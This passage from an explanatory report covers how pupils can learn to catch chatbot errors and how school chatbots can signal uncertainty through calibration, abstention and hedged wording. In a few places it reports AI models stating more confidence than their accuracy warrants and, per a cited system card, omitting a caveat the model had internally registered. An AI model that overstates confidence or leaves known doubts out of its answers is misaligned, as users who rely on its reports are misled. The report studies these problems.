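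The text did make students rate themselves higher on understanding how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, though not on knowing its limits, perhaps because they already knew about those. The text would have looked like a success if Puppart and Aru had measured only these self-ratings.

Even a brief warning can change what pupils do. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) had 252 school students use maths tutoring software, with or without a message that its on-screen helper might make mistakes. Students who saw the message asked for more hints. That could be a sign of healthy caution, but the experiment measured only how the students worked, not whether they found errors.

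### Practice on planted errors

A teacher can also let pupils catch a chatbot making mistakes. The University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) describes AI Puzzlers, a game in which children complete patterns of coloured blocks, then ask chatbots to solve the same puzzles and explain their solutions. The chatbots nearly always failed. A child can see that a pattern is wrong without any outside knowledge, and can compare the chatbot's confident explanation with its incorrect picture. There is some reason to expect this to make her more careful, since younger children who had heard false statements checked new claims more thoroughly in Orticio and colleagues' experiments. But the game doesn't give her a way to find a wrong date in a paragraph of history, which does take outside knowledge. It also depends on finding puzzles that current models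 fail.

*When AI Gets It Wrong* (Tian, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious approach, in which children learn to detect made-up answers by building their own chatbots. Ozturk and colleagues, an overlapping group, used a similar method in workshops that show one way to plant errors. Each time a pupil tested her chatbot, a separate model graded her instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any of the three was poor, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but still fluent and in character. Nothing on the screen revealed this, and pupils could not turn it off. They could have a second model fact-check a reply, compare two models' answers side by side, and see the model's confidence on a bar from 0 to 100.

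After the course, the middle- and high-school pupils rated themselves as more aware of made-up answers. On a five-point scale that seems to have run from −2 to 2, the average rose from 0.81 to 1.35 in middle school and from 1.04 to 1.65 in high school. These gains are large but self-reported. The six statements behind the score included "I know how to check if a chatbot's answer is true" and one about being able to identify a made-up answer. A pupil can agree more strongly with both and still accept a wrong answer. The survey also had some knowledge questions, such as whether confident wording guarantees a correct answer, but even a perfect score on those would show only that a pupil knows errors happen. The study had no untaught comparison group, and at most 39 pupils answered.

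Greater confidence may even be a drawback. The middle-schoolers also became much surer that they could build a trustworthy chatbot, and their average rose from 0.10 to 1.06 on the same scale. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students tended to judge the solutions less accurately if they were more confident of spotting AI errors, though that link could be due to chance. If a course makes pupils feel like experts without making them more accurate, they may check answers less than before.

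The rule for planting errors could also mislead pupils. Wrong answers stopped once a pupil's instructions were clear enough, so she might conclude that careful instructions always prevent errors. They do help when a chatbot has misunderstood the question, but the chatbot gets "When did the footbridge open?" wrong even though the question is clear.

Errors planted in a classroom exercise have to resemble a chatbot's real errors, which have no detectable style. If the planted errors have one, pupils will learn to detect the style. *Helping Students Identify Hallucinations and Misinformation in Common Public Issues*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a college exercise in which students generally found the planted errors, but by noticing sudden changes of style or examples that didn't match the argument. They did little to challenge the false medical claim that a discredited "terrain theory"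 of disease could replace germ theory. This is an instructor's account of one exercise, but it fits the finding that spelling mistakes put children off a web page while false facts did not.

A good exercise would therefore mix real chatbot errors with a larger number of right answers. The teacher would mark pupils down for rejecting right answers as well as for accepting wrong ones, and tell them after each answer whether they had judged it correctly. Some weeks later, she would test them on new answers, because help in the moment doesn't necessarily teach a lasting skill. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that talking with an AI made people believe less misinformation but did not lastingly improve their ability to recognise it.

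### Leaving the answer to check it

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about it, instead of studying the page for signs of quality. Professional fact-checkers work this way, but hardly any of the high-school students in Breakstone and colleagues' survey did. Schools can teach it. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues had teachers in one American school district give six 50-minute lessons on it in high-school government classes. A total of 499 students, from these classes and similar ones without the lessons, took tests of how well they judged online sources. Those who had the lessons improved significantly more.

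This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the short text or the chatbot workshops, because the researchers tested what students could do and compared them with students who had no lessons. The lessons took about five hours, though, and the tests were about websites. Students can look up who owns a website, but a chatbot's answer often names no source, so they have to check the claim itself.

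For the footbridge, she would first pick out the detail that matters, the date. Then she would search for when the bridge opened without typing 1887, because AI systems are more likely to go wrong when a question contains a mistake. She would scroll past the AI summary, which might repeat the error, and open a source likely to have reliable records, such as the town archive or a local history society. If two such sources gave 1891 and neither had copied the other, she could correct her page. The main advantage of this method over waiting for an answer to sound wrong is that she doesn't need to know anything about the bridge beforehand.

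But pupils have to use the method, and access to sources doesn't ensure that they will. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2025), most learners missed a teaching chatbot's errors even though they could check reading materials and the internet. Abdelghani and colleagues' students rarely asked a second question, though it would have taken only one more line of typing, and opening an archive's website takes much longer.

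Lateral reading is probably the best choice for a school, and students can practise it on chatbot answers with planted errors. A short text about AI's limits should not be used alone, because the one experiment with high-school students gives some reason to think it makes them reject good answers. All three methods are guesswork for nine- or ten-year-olds, because none of these experiments measured whether teaching helped children that young reject a chatbot's wrong answers and accept its right ones.

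Even a well-taught pupil can't check everything. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and each check takes three minutes, she will spend an hour on average for every error she finds. Few 13-year-olds will do that, and it would be a poor use of their time. Checking becomes practical only if pupils can tell which few answers need it. The chatbot could help by expressing uncertainty. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot did so. But this helps pupils choose what to check only if the chatbot expresses more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

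## Getting a confidence signal worth showing

Any indication of uncertainty that a chatbot shows a pupil is based on a confidence signal, the system's estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Wording, colour and layout can't add information that the signal lacks. If the signal is as high for a wrong date for the footbridge as for a right one, every display based on it will present both dates as equally likely to be correct.

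### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be well calibrated but poor at ranking, or the reverse. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which lets a pupil take the numbers literally. Ranking is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, which shows a pupil where to look for errors.

Suppose a developer checks 250 of a chatbot's answers. The chatbot marked 200 of them 90%, and 82% of those are right. It marked the other 50 answers 60%, and 70% of those are right. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and weights it by the group's share of all answers:

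(200/250) × |0.90 − 0.82| + (50/250) × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.064 + 0.020 = 0.084

Perfect calibration would give an error of zero. The confidence here is off by 8.4 percentage points on average, too high in the large group and too low in the small one.

The result depends on how the developer groups the answers, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). With all 250 answers in one group, the average confidence is 84% and the accuracy 79.6%, so the error drops to 0.044. It drops only because the chatbot's overconfidence and underconfidence now partly cancel out.

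A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence signal useful. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70% has an error of zero, but readers can't use its marks to tell which answers are wrong. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues used the usual metric, AUROC, which is how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The 250 answers above score only 56%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, because 36 of the 51 wrong answers are marked 90%.

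Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. The developer can show 82% wherever the chatbot says 90%, and 70% wherever it says 60%. This reduces the calibration error on these questions to zero, but the answers stay in the same order, so the ranking stays at 56%. Such corrections may also fail on new material. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that a model's self-assessment gets worse when the questions change. A school developer should therefore choose a signal for how well it ranks answers, then correct its calibration on questions that pupils have typed, including their misspellings and muddled assumptions.

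### The probabilities behind the words

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text before it picks one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word. When the model had split a word into pieces, they took the geometric mean of the pieces' probabilities. If the model wrote "1887" in two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the word would score 0.6.

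Using the model's word probabilities as a confidence signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. But commercial services usually hide them, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). The probabilities also depend on wording as well as facts. "Opened" may get a low probability only because "was completed" would have fit just as well.

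Training affects these numbers too. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model that has only learned to predict text tends to be well calibrated. If its probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce its prediction error, so training pushes them down. Later training rewards answers that score well, which removes this pressure. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before this later training and less so after it.

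### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can tell a chatbot to give each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. This adds a few words to the output and works with any model. But the number is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* argues that a model learns from its training text how people sound when they are confident, but not how accurate those people are.

Language models usually state confidence between 80% and 100%, according to earlier research cited by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. Xu and Wen's team tested three models from 2024 and found that a model stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layman, although its accuracy was about the same. A school chatbot told to act as an expert tutor might therefore state more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

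Models seem to have better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity. The direction that represents this signal is almost at right angles to the one that represents stated confidence. The researchers adjusted the internal activity until the two matched, which made stated confidence much better calibrated. A school that rents a commercial chatbot can't do this because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

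Xu and colleagues used a simpler method. They asked the model for its confidence separately from its answers. On expert-level physics questions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.21. But the model was estimating how many questions in a batch of ten it would get right, which doesn't help a pupil decide which of the ten to check.

### Asking more than once

Software can also ask a chatbot the same question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. If 1887 comes up four times and six other years come up once each, the confidence is 40%. This would have exposed the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. The method needs no access to the model's workings, but ten answers cost roughly ten times as much as one.

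Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model makes every time. When GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 of Deutsch and Oca's trials, this method would have reported 100% confidence. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text. If a local history website gave 1887 and other sites copied it, the chatbot might answer 1887 ten times out of ten. Even when the answers vary, the most common one can be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and every answer was 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, so at least five of the ten answers gave the same wrong number.

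Combining the three methods is unlikely to solve this, because a model that has learned a wrong date well will probably both assign it a high probability and state high confidence in it. Catching such an error requires checking the date against an outside source.

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on several models. The table gives their results for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on SimpleQA and on PopQA, another set of factual questions. A refusal counts as zero confidence in the ranking and is left out of the calibration error.

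| Source of the signal | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: ranking | PopQA: calibration error | PopQA: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.69 | 71% | 0.32 | 81% |
| Stated number | 0.56 | 73% | 0.31 | 74% |
| Agreement among answers | 0.34 | 78% | 0.22 | 78% |

Agreement gave the best calibration on both sets, though an error of 0.22 is still large. No method ranked answers best on both.

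The best way to ask for a confidence signal varies by model. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence numbers ranked its answers no better than guessing (49%). Telling it to hedge if uncertain, then converting its hedges into numbers, raised this to 82%. GPT-5 did better with numbers (72%) than with hedges (53%). A developer who changes the model behind a school chatbot therefore has to test the signal again.

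### What recent models know about their own errors

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in research mathematics that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed those already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine of them, or 10%. Its calibration error was 0.51, yet its ranking accuracy was 71%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70.

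So a model can be very overconfident and still rank its answers fairly well by how likely they are to be right. But the ranking figure rests on only nine successes, some of them closely related. Letting the model pick the problems also made overconfidence more likely, since it would tend to pick ones whose difficulty it had underestimated. And predicting success before starting on a research problem is different from judging a finished answer about a footbridge.

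The questions in ConfidenceBench are closer to ordinary use. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, exact calculations and requests for a particular word in a well-known book. Others could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models gave an answer and a confidence for each question. The researchers graded the models by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% each time gets 0.1875.

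Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the fifteen models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all of its confidence ratings were either around 25% or above 80%. In every family, the larger model beat the smaller one of the same generation. A school that chooses a small model to save money should therefore expect a poorer confidence signal as well as more errors.

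The researchers also conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration conflict, because the two models in question tied with a Brier score of 0.103, and that score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. All fifteen models have newer successors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, offers limited evidence that a newer model can still leave doubts out of its answers. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words revealed cases in which it had registered an important caveat but omitted it from its response. Most of the transcripts came from an early version, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

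### A warning flag on 1,000 answers

The simplest way to use a confidence signal is to put a warning on every answer whose confidence falls below a chosen level. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, the warning might appear on 30 of the wrong answers and 95 right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 76% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 | 98% |
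| All answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 95% |

These numbers are invented but realistic. By the measure described above, this flag ranks answers correctly 75% of the time, about as often as the signals Tao and colleagues tested. If each check takes three minutes, a pupil who checks only flagged answers finds an error every twelve and a half minutes instead of every hour.

She may stop checking flagged answers, because most flags are false alarms. There is a 44% chance that the first three she checks will all be right. If they are, she could reasonably conclude that the flag means nothing, although a flagged answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

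The other danger is that a pupil may take a missing flag as a sign that someone has checked the answer. In fact, 20 of the 50 errors are in unflagged answers. Suppose she used to check one answer in ten at random, which would catch about 5 of the 50 errors. If she now ignores the flags and trusts every unflagged answer, she will catch none, so the flags will have made her worse off.

Villavicencio and colleagues found something similar when 192 people answered medical questions with a language model's help. Those who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning did fewer web searches and opened fewer links than those who saw no scores. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. Every answer in that group came with scores, so the study didn't directly test how people treat unflagged answers.

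False alarms make up a larger share of the flags when the chatbot is more accurate. The flag above catches 60% of wrong answers and marks 10% of right ones. At those rates, it would mark 105 of 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, and 94% of the marked answers would be right. If the chatbot were right 70% of the time, the flag would mark 250 answers, and 28% of those would be right. Lowering the confidence level that triggers the flag would reduce false alarms but leave more errors unmarked.

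### When a chatbot should decline to answer

The chatbot can withhold an answer when its confidence is too low. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer whenever it has a better than 50% chance of being right. If the harm is three times the good, the threshold rises to 75%, and if it is nine times the good, to 90%. This rule needs a calibrated confidence signal. In the example of 250 answers, a 90% threshold would let through answers that are right only 82% of the time.

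Kalai and colleagues propose building the same rule into the tests that developers use to compare models. Developers would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is three points for a threshold of 75%. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

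Ordinary tests don't penalize wrong answers, so they reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know" and one gave some. A developer who wants to rank highly therefore has little reason to train a model to decline to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a difficult test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, does penalize wrong answers, by subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, which implies that it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon declined to answer far more often, and its published results imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model ranks higher depends on the size of the penalty for wrong answers.

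| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 (the test's own rule) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

The last row assumes that a higher penalty would not change either model's behaviour. Gemini 4 Carbon's behaviour looks safer for a pupil who copies whatever she reads, but a pupil who checks everything might prefer the other model's extra right answers.

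Scores on this test have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, and the current version is harder because the company has removed the questions that had become too easy. But newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and scored about the same.

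A model can also avoid errors by declining too much. Of the questions it didn't get right, Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4%, the lowest rate of any model. But its overall score was not among the top three, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right. Pupils would soon give up on a chatbot that declined half of their homework questions, though most homework questions would be far easier than the ones in this test.

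When a chatbot isn't sure of a precise answer, it can often give a vaguer one that it is confident in, instead of guessing or refusing. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". For the footbridge, the chatbot could say that the bridge opened in the late nineteenth century, add that it doesn't know the exact date and suggest asking the town archive. That answer is true whether the year was 1887 or 1891, and it gives the girl something to write while she finds out.

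## Choosing words for doubt

A vaguer answer isn't always enough. The girl's teacher may want the exact year, for instance, and a chatbot that is 60% confident in 1887 could reasonably give that year with some sign of doubt. Its developer must then choose between wordings such as "I'm not sure, but", "it's unclear", "very likely" and "60%". Adults respond differently to different wordings, but there is much less evidence about children.

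### Eight medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of hedge with no hedge. In the study, 404 American adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer from memory, and they could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers labelled as coming from a fictional "AI system A", which were actually from Microsoft's Copilot and included links to sources. Four of the AI's eight answers were wrong.

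One of the groups with AI saw only plain answers. In the other two, half the answers opened with either a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or an impersonal one ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

| Group | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
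|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 64% | 67% | 12% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 52% | 10% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% | 60% | 11% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74% | 35% | 22% | – |

People in the last row never saw the AI's answers, so their figures show how often they reached the same wrong answer, or missed the right one, on their own.

First-person hedges significantly raised accuracy and reduced overall agreement with the AI, from 81% to 75%. They also lowered people's confidence in its answers. Impersonal hedges shifted all three measures in the same direction, but by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in accuracy or agreement, so the first person is a reasonable choice for a designer, but there isn't clear evidence here that it works better than impersonal wording.

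Within the same group, participants rejected the AI's right answers more often when they were hedged than when they were stated plainly. The table doesn't show this difference, since all three groups with AI rejected about the same share of right answers overall.

| Answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answers | 56% | 7% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48% | 11% |
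| Impersonal group, plain answers | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52% | 17% |

An impersonal hedge on a right answer more than tripled the chance that people would reject it. A first-person hedge led people to reject fewer right answers than an impersonal one did, but it did less to stop them accepting the wrong answer it was attached to. First-person hedges also seem to have helped people reject wrong answers that had no hedge. People in the first-person group accepted 56% of these, compared with 67% among people who never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers.

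People's explanations of the hedges fit this pattern. Those who read "I'm not sure" more often attributed the doubt to the system's limitations (21%, against 7% in the impersonal group). Those who read "it's unclear" more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). Readers have reason to doubt all of a system's answers if they think it is weak, but only the answer in front of them if they think the question is hard. An impersonal hedge might therefore work better when a developer's confidence signal is good at picking out errors. This reading is tentative because Kim and colleagues had not planned to analyse right and wrong answers separately.

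Randomly placed hedges could improve accuracy because people had a better source to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. The group without AI, nearly all of whom searched for themselves, had the highest accuracy. A hedge about the footbridge will help the girl much less if she has no archive or local history to consult.

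The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, and hedges look less useful when errors are rare. Suppose the chatbot put an impersonal hedge on each of the 125 flagged answers in the earlier example, of which 30 were wrong and 95 right. If pupils reacted as these adults did, they would reject about five more wrong answers and eleven more right ones. With first-person hedges, they would reject two or three more wrong answers and about three more right ones, not counting any effect on the unhedged answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a pupil does next. Rejecting a right date does her little harm if she looks it up and finds that it was right.

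First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, although they didn't rate it as less trustworthy. One participant called it "very non-committal". Pupils who feel the same way could switch to a chatbot that never hedges, and would then gain nothing from the hedges. The experiment lasted about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would leave or stop noticing the hedges.

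The participants were also unusually careful readers. They needed a 99% approval rating and at least 2,000 completed tasks on Amazon's marketplace for online work, and the researchers excluded 38% of responses under rules set in advance. A tired 13-year-old is likely to miss more hedges than they did.

### A teaching chatbot that always hedged

*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, gives figures for the teaching chatbot experiment mentioned earlier. The 177 college students and adult learners studied introductory statistics using a chatbot with planted errors. They could report problems with a button and earn a small bonus for doing so, yet on average they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60%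 to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none.

Li and colleagues, from the same research group, then separately tested two changes to a teaching chatbot for science and maths. One version always expressed uncertainty, and another gave shorter answers.

Hedging led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. A hedge on every answer is a general warning and, like Puppart and Aru's text, may lead learners to reject right answers too. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the signal more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Some learners apparently did stop, which means missing the chatbot's correct explanations as well as its errors.

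Shorter answers helped learners notice faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other resources more. The first result makes sense, because a contradiction between two steps is easier to see when fewer sentences separate them. Shorter answers would help learners spot the error in a maths solution like the one in which a girl's age changed halfway through, but would do little to help them spot a wrong opening date, which contradicts nothing else in the answer.

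The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so differences between the learners could account for part of the results. The learners were probably adults. Li (2025) studied only adult learners in a doctoral thesis on the same subject, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*.

### What "likely" means

Hedges can also differ in strength. "Probably" expresses less doubt than "possibly", and Steyvers and colleagues found that adults respond to such differences. A developer who wants to express 60% confidence in words needs to know which phrase people take to mean 60%.

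Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled earlier studies in psychology and decision science to find the average probability that people attach to each of 115 phrases. Each average rests on about 336 ratings. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered science questions and used the same phrases to express its confidence. For each phrase, the researchers searched for the probability that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

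| Phrase | Average meaning for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| sure | 83% | 84% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The phrases' scores run from exactly 0% to exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers stretched them to fill the scale. The zero for "likely" can't mean that GPT-4o was wrong whenever it used the word, and the order of the phrases is more informative than the numbers. People take "very likely" to be much stronger than "I think", but on these questions GPT-4o was more often right when it said "I think".

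On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's phrases, read by their ordinary meanings, gave a right answer more confident wording than a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using the fitted values raised this to about 60%, which is still poor. On the science questions, values fitted to one model worked fairly well for others, so models seem to use some phrases in similar ways. Smaller models used a narrower range of phrases, which is another drawback for a school that picks one to save money.

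A developer can avoid this problem by having software choose the hedges instead of the model. The software can take a calibrated confidence signal and insert a simple phrase whose ordinary meaning is close to it, such as "I think" for 60% or "very likely" for 85%. It should insert only one phrase, because earlier research cited by Duan and colleagues found that people tend to average the meanings of several. "I think it's very likely" would then mean about 74%, so the extra hedge would make the claim stronger than "I think" alone.

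These averages conceal differences between people. "Almost certain" and "absolutely certain" both come out at 92%, most likely because the figures come from different studies with different participants. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) gives more direct evidence. Three people sorted GPT-4o's English answers by whether the wording expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45. They mostly agreed on which phrases were weak, but disagreed more often over whether a phrase was moderate or strong. Most readers will therefore recognise "I'm not sure" as doubt, but one may read "most likely" as a caution and another as near certainty.

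The pooled table has no separate figures for children or teenagers. The research with children described earlier is about hesitant and confident speakers, not the meaning of particular words. It suggests that an eight-year-old will understand "I'm not sure", but doesn't show whether she will distinguish "likely" from "very likely". A teacher could quickly check how a class understands "likely" by asking how many of ten answers marked "likely" they would expect to be right. If the replies range from four to nine, the word is no use for conveying 66%. Until someone tests this with the intended age group, two clearly different levels of doubt are safer than five.

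### Hedges in other languages

Many pupils use chatbots in a language other than English, and a hedge tested in English may work differently in translation. Rathi and colleagues gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and told them to include a phrase expressing confidence. GPT-4o's answers that expressed strong certainty were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Two smaller Llama models, made by Meta, were wrong in 39% and 49% of such answers across the five languages.

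GPT-4o also followed each language's conventions. In Japanese, where speakers routinely soften what they say, 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty, compared with about 4% in English. In Mandarin, 80% expressed strong certainty. The extra hedging may not make Japanese answers safer.

To find out how readers respond, the researchers showed bilingual speakers hard geography questions, each with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They never saw the model's answer, so only the wording could influence them. The same people were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. The model hedged more in Japanese, but participants' greater readiness to ignore those hedges cancelled out the benefit.

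Japanese speakers often hear "I think" from people who are quite sure, so they have good reason not to take it as a strong sign of doubt. Pupils using any language could learn to discount a chatbot's hedges in the same way if it hedges too often. For example, if it begins half its answers with "I'm not sure, but" and most of those answers are right, pupils may come to treat the phrase as politeness. This is an inference from a comparison between languages, and an experiment that followed the same pupils for several weeks would be a better test.

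### Words or percentages

A percentage avoids some of these problems. The meaning of "60%" doesn't depend on politeness or translation, and a teacher can check it by counting how many of the answers marked 60% are right. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which showing a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance on tasks such as answering questions.

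But Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that people, even experts, often misread numerical probabilities and tend to find words more natural. A percentage also suggests precision that the signal may not have. With calibration errors as large as those Tao and colleagues found, "83%" is little better than "probably", though it looks far more scientific. Many eight-year-olds haven't learned percentages.

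None of these experiments gave one group words and another group percentages for the same chatbot answers, so the choice rests more on reasoning than on evidence. A plain phrase is the obvious starting point for younger pupils. Older ones could see a phrase together with a count, such as "I'm not sure. About six in ten answers like this are right." The count gives the phrase a fixed meaning and, unlike a bare "60%", makes clear what the number refers to. Showing a count is honest only if the developer has checked the figure on real questions from pupils. Confidence bars are a third option, but they have their own difficulties.

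### Saying "I" to a 13-year-old

The wording with the best evidence in adults is "I'm not sure", but its use of the first person is a concern with young users. A chatbot that calls itself "I" may seem more like a person, and children may then trust it more, which would counteract the hedge's effect of lowering trust.

In a related study, *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) worked with 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each child read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot was warm and spoke in the first person, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it was supportive but more detached, and pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings. The conversations were almost the same length and gave similar advice.

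The children rated the warm chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30 on a five-point scale) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). They also liked it more and felt closer to it. Of those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the detached one. Among parents, the figures were 53% and 29%. The children who preferred the warm chatbot tended to be more anxious and have poorer family relationships, so the children most attracted to this style may have the fewest people to check an answer with.

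The result for trust is weaker than the one for human-likeness. It comes from a single question, answered on a scale from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". After a conversation about hurt feelings, a child may well have taken this to mean trusting the chatbot with a secret rather than trusting its facts. Kim, Xie and Yang also conclude that the children found both chatbots equally helpful, but the gap in helpfulness ratings (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31). The helpfulness gap was not statistically significant in their adjusted analysis, which does not show that there was no difference.

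Greater trust would matter if it extended to the chatbot's factual claims, because there is some evidence that trust does harm when the chatbot is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study of people searching for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right one. In the statistics experiment at Stevens, learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. Both findings are correlations, and people who know the subject may trust the chatbot less because they can see its mistakes.

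None of this shows that a plain "I'm not sure" is risky. The children in Kim, Xie and Yang's study saw no hedges or factual questions. Besides using "I", the warm chatbot praised the student, claimed to care and promised always to be there, while the detached one mentioned once that AI has no feelings and otherwise gave general advice in a neutral tone. Any of these differences could have produced the result. In the medical experiment, which isolated the wording of the hedge, adults who read first-person hedges rated the system no more human-like than those who read plain answers (3.00 against 3.07 on a five-point scale). Children could react differently, but the adult result shows that "I" doesn't automatically make a system seem more human-like.

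An AI system should keep the "I'm not sure" and leave out the affection. "I'm not sure about this date" is enough to convey the system's limit. "Sorry, I'm not totally sure, but I'm always here to help you!" adds the sort of language that children in the study found trustworthy. Nobody has tested whether the warmth would cancel out the doubt, but a homework answer loses nothing if the warmth is left out.

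First-person wording also needs care when it expresses confidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger in which first-person phrases such as "I feel like" persuaded people more than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". The first person may therefore strengthen any message it carries, which is useful in "I'm not sure it was 1887" but harmful in "I'm sure it was 1887".

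### One wrong date, four ways

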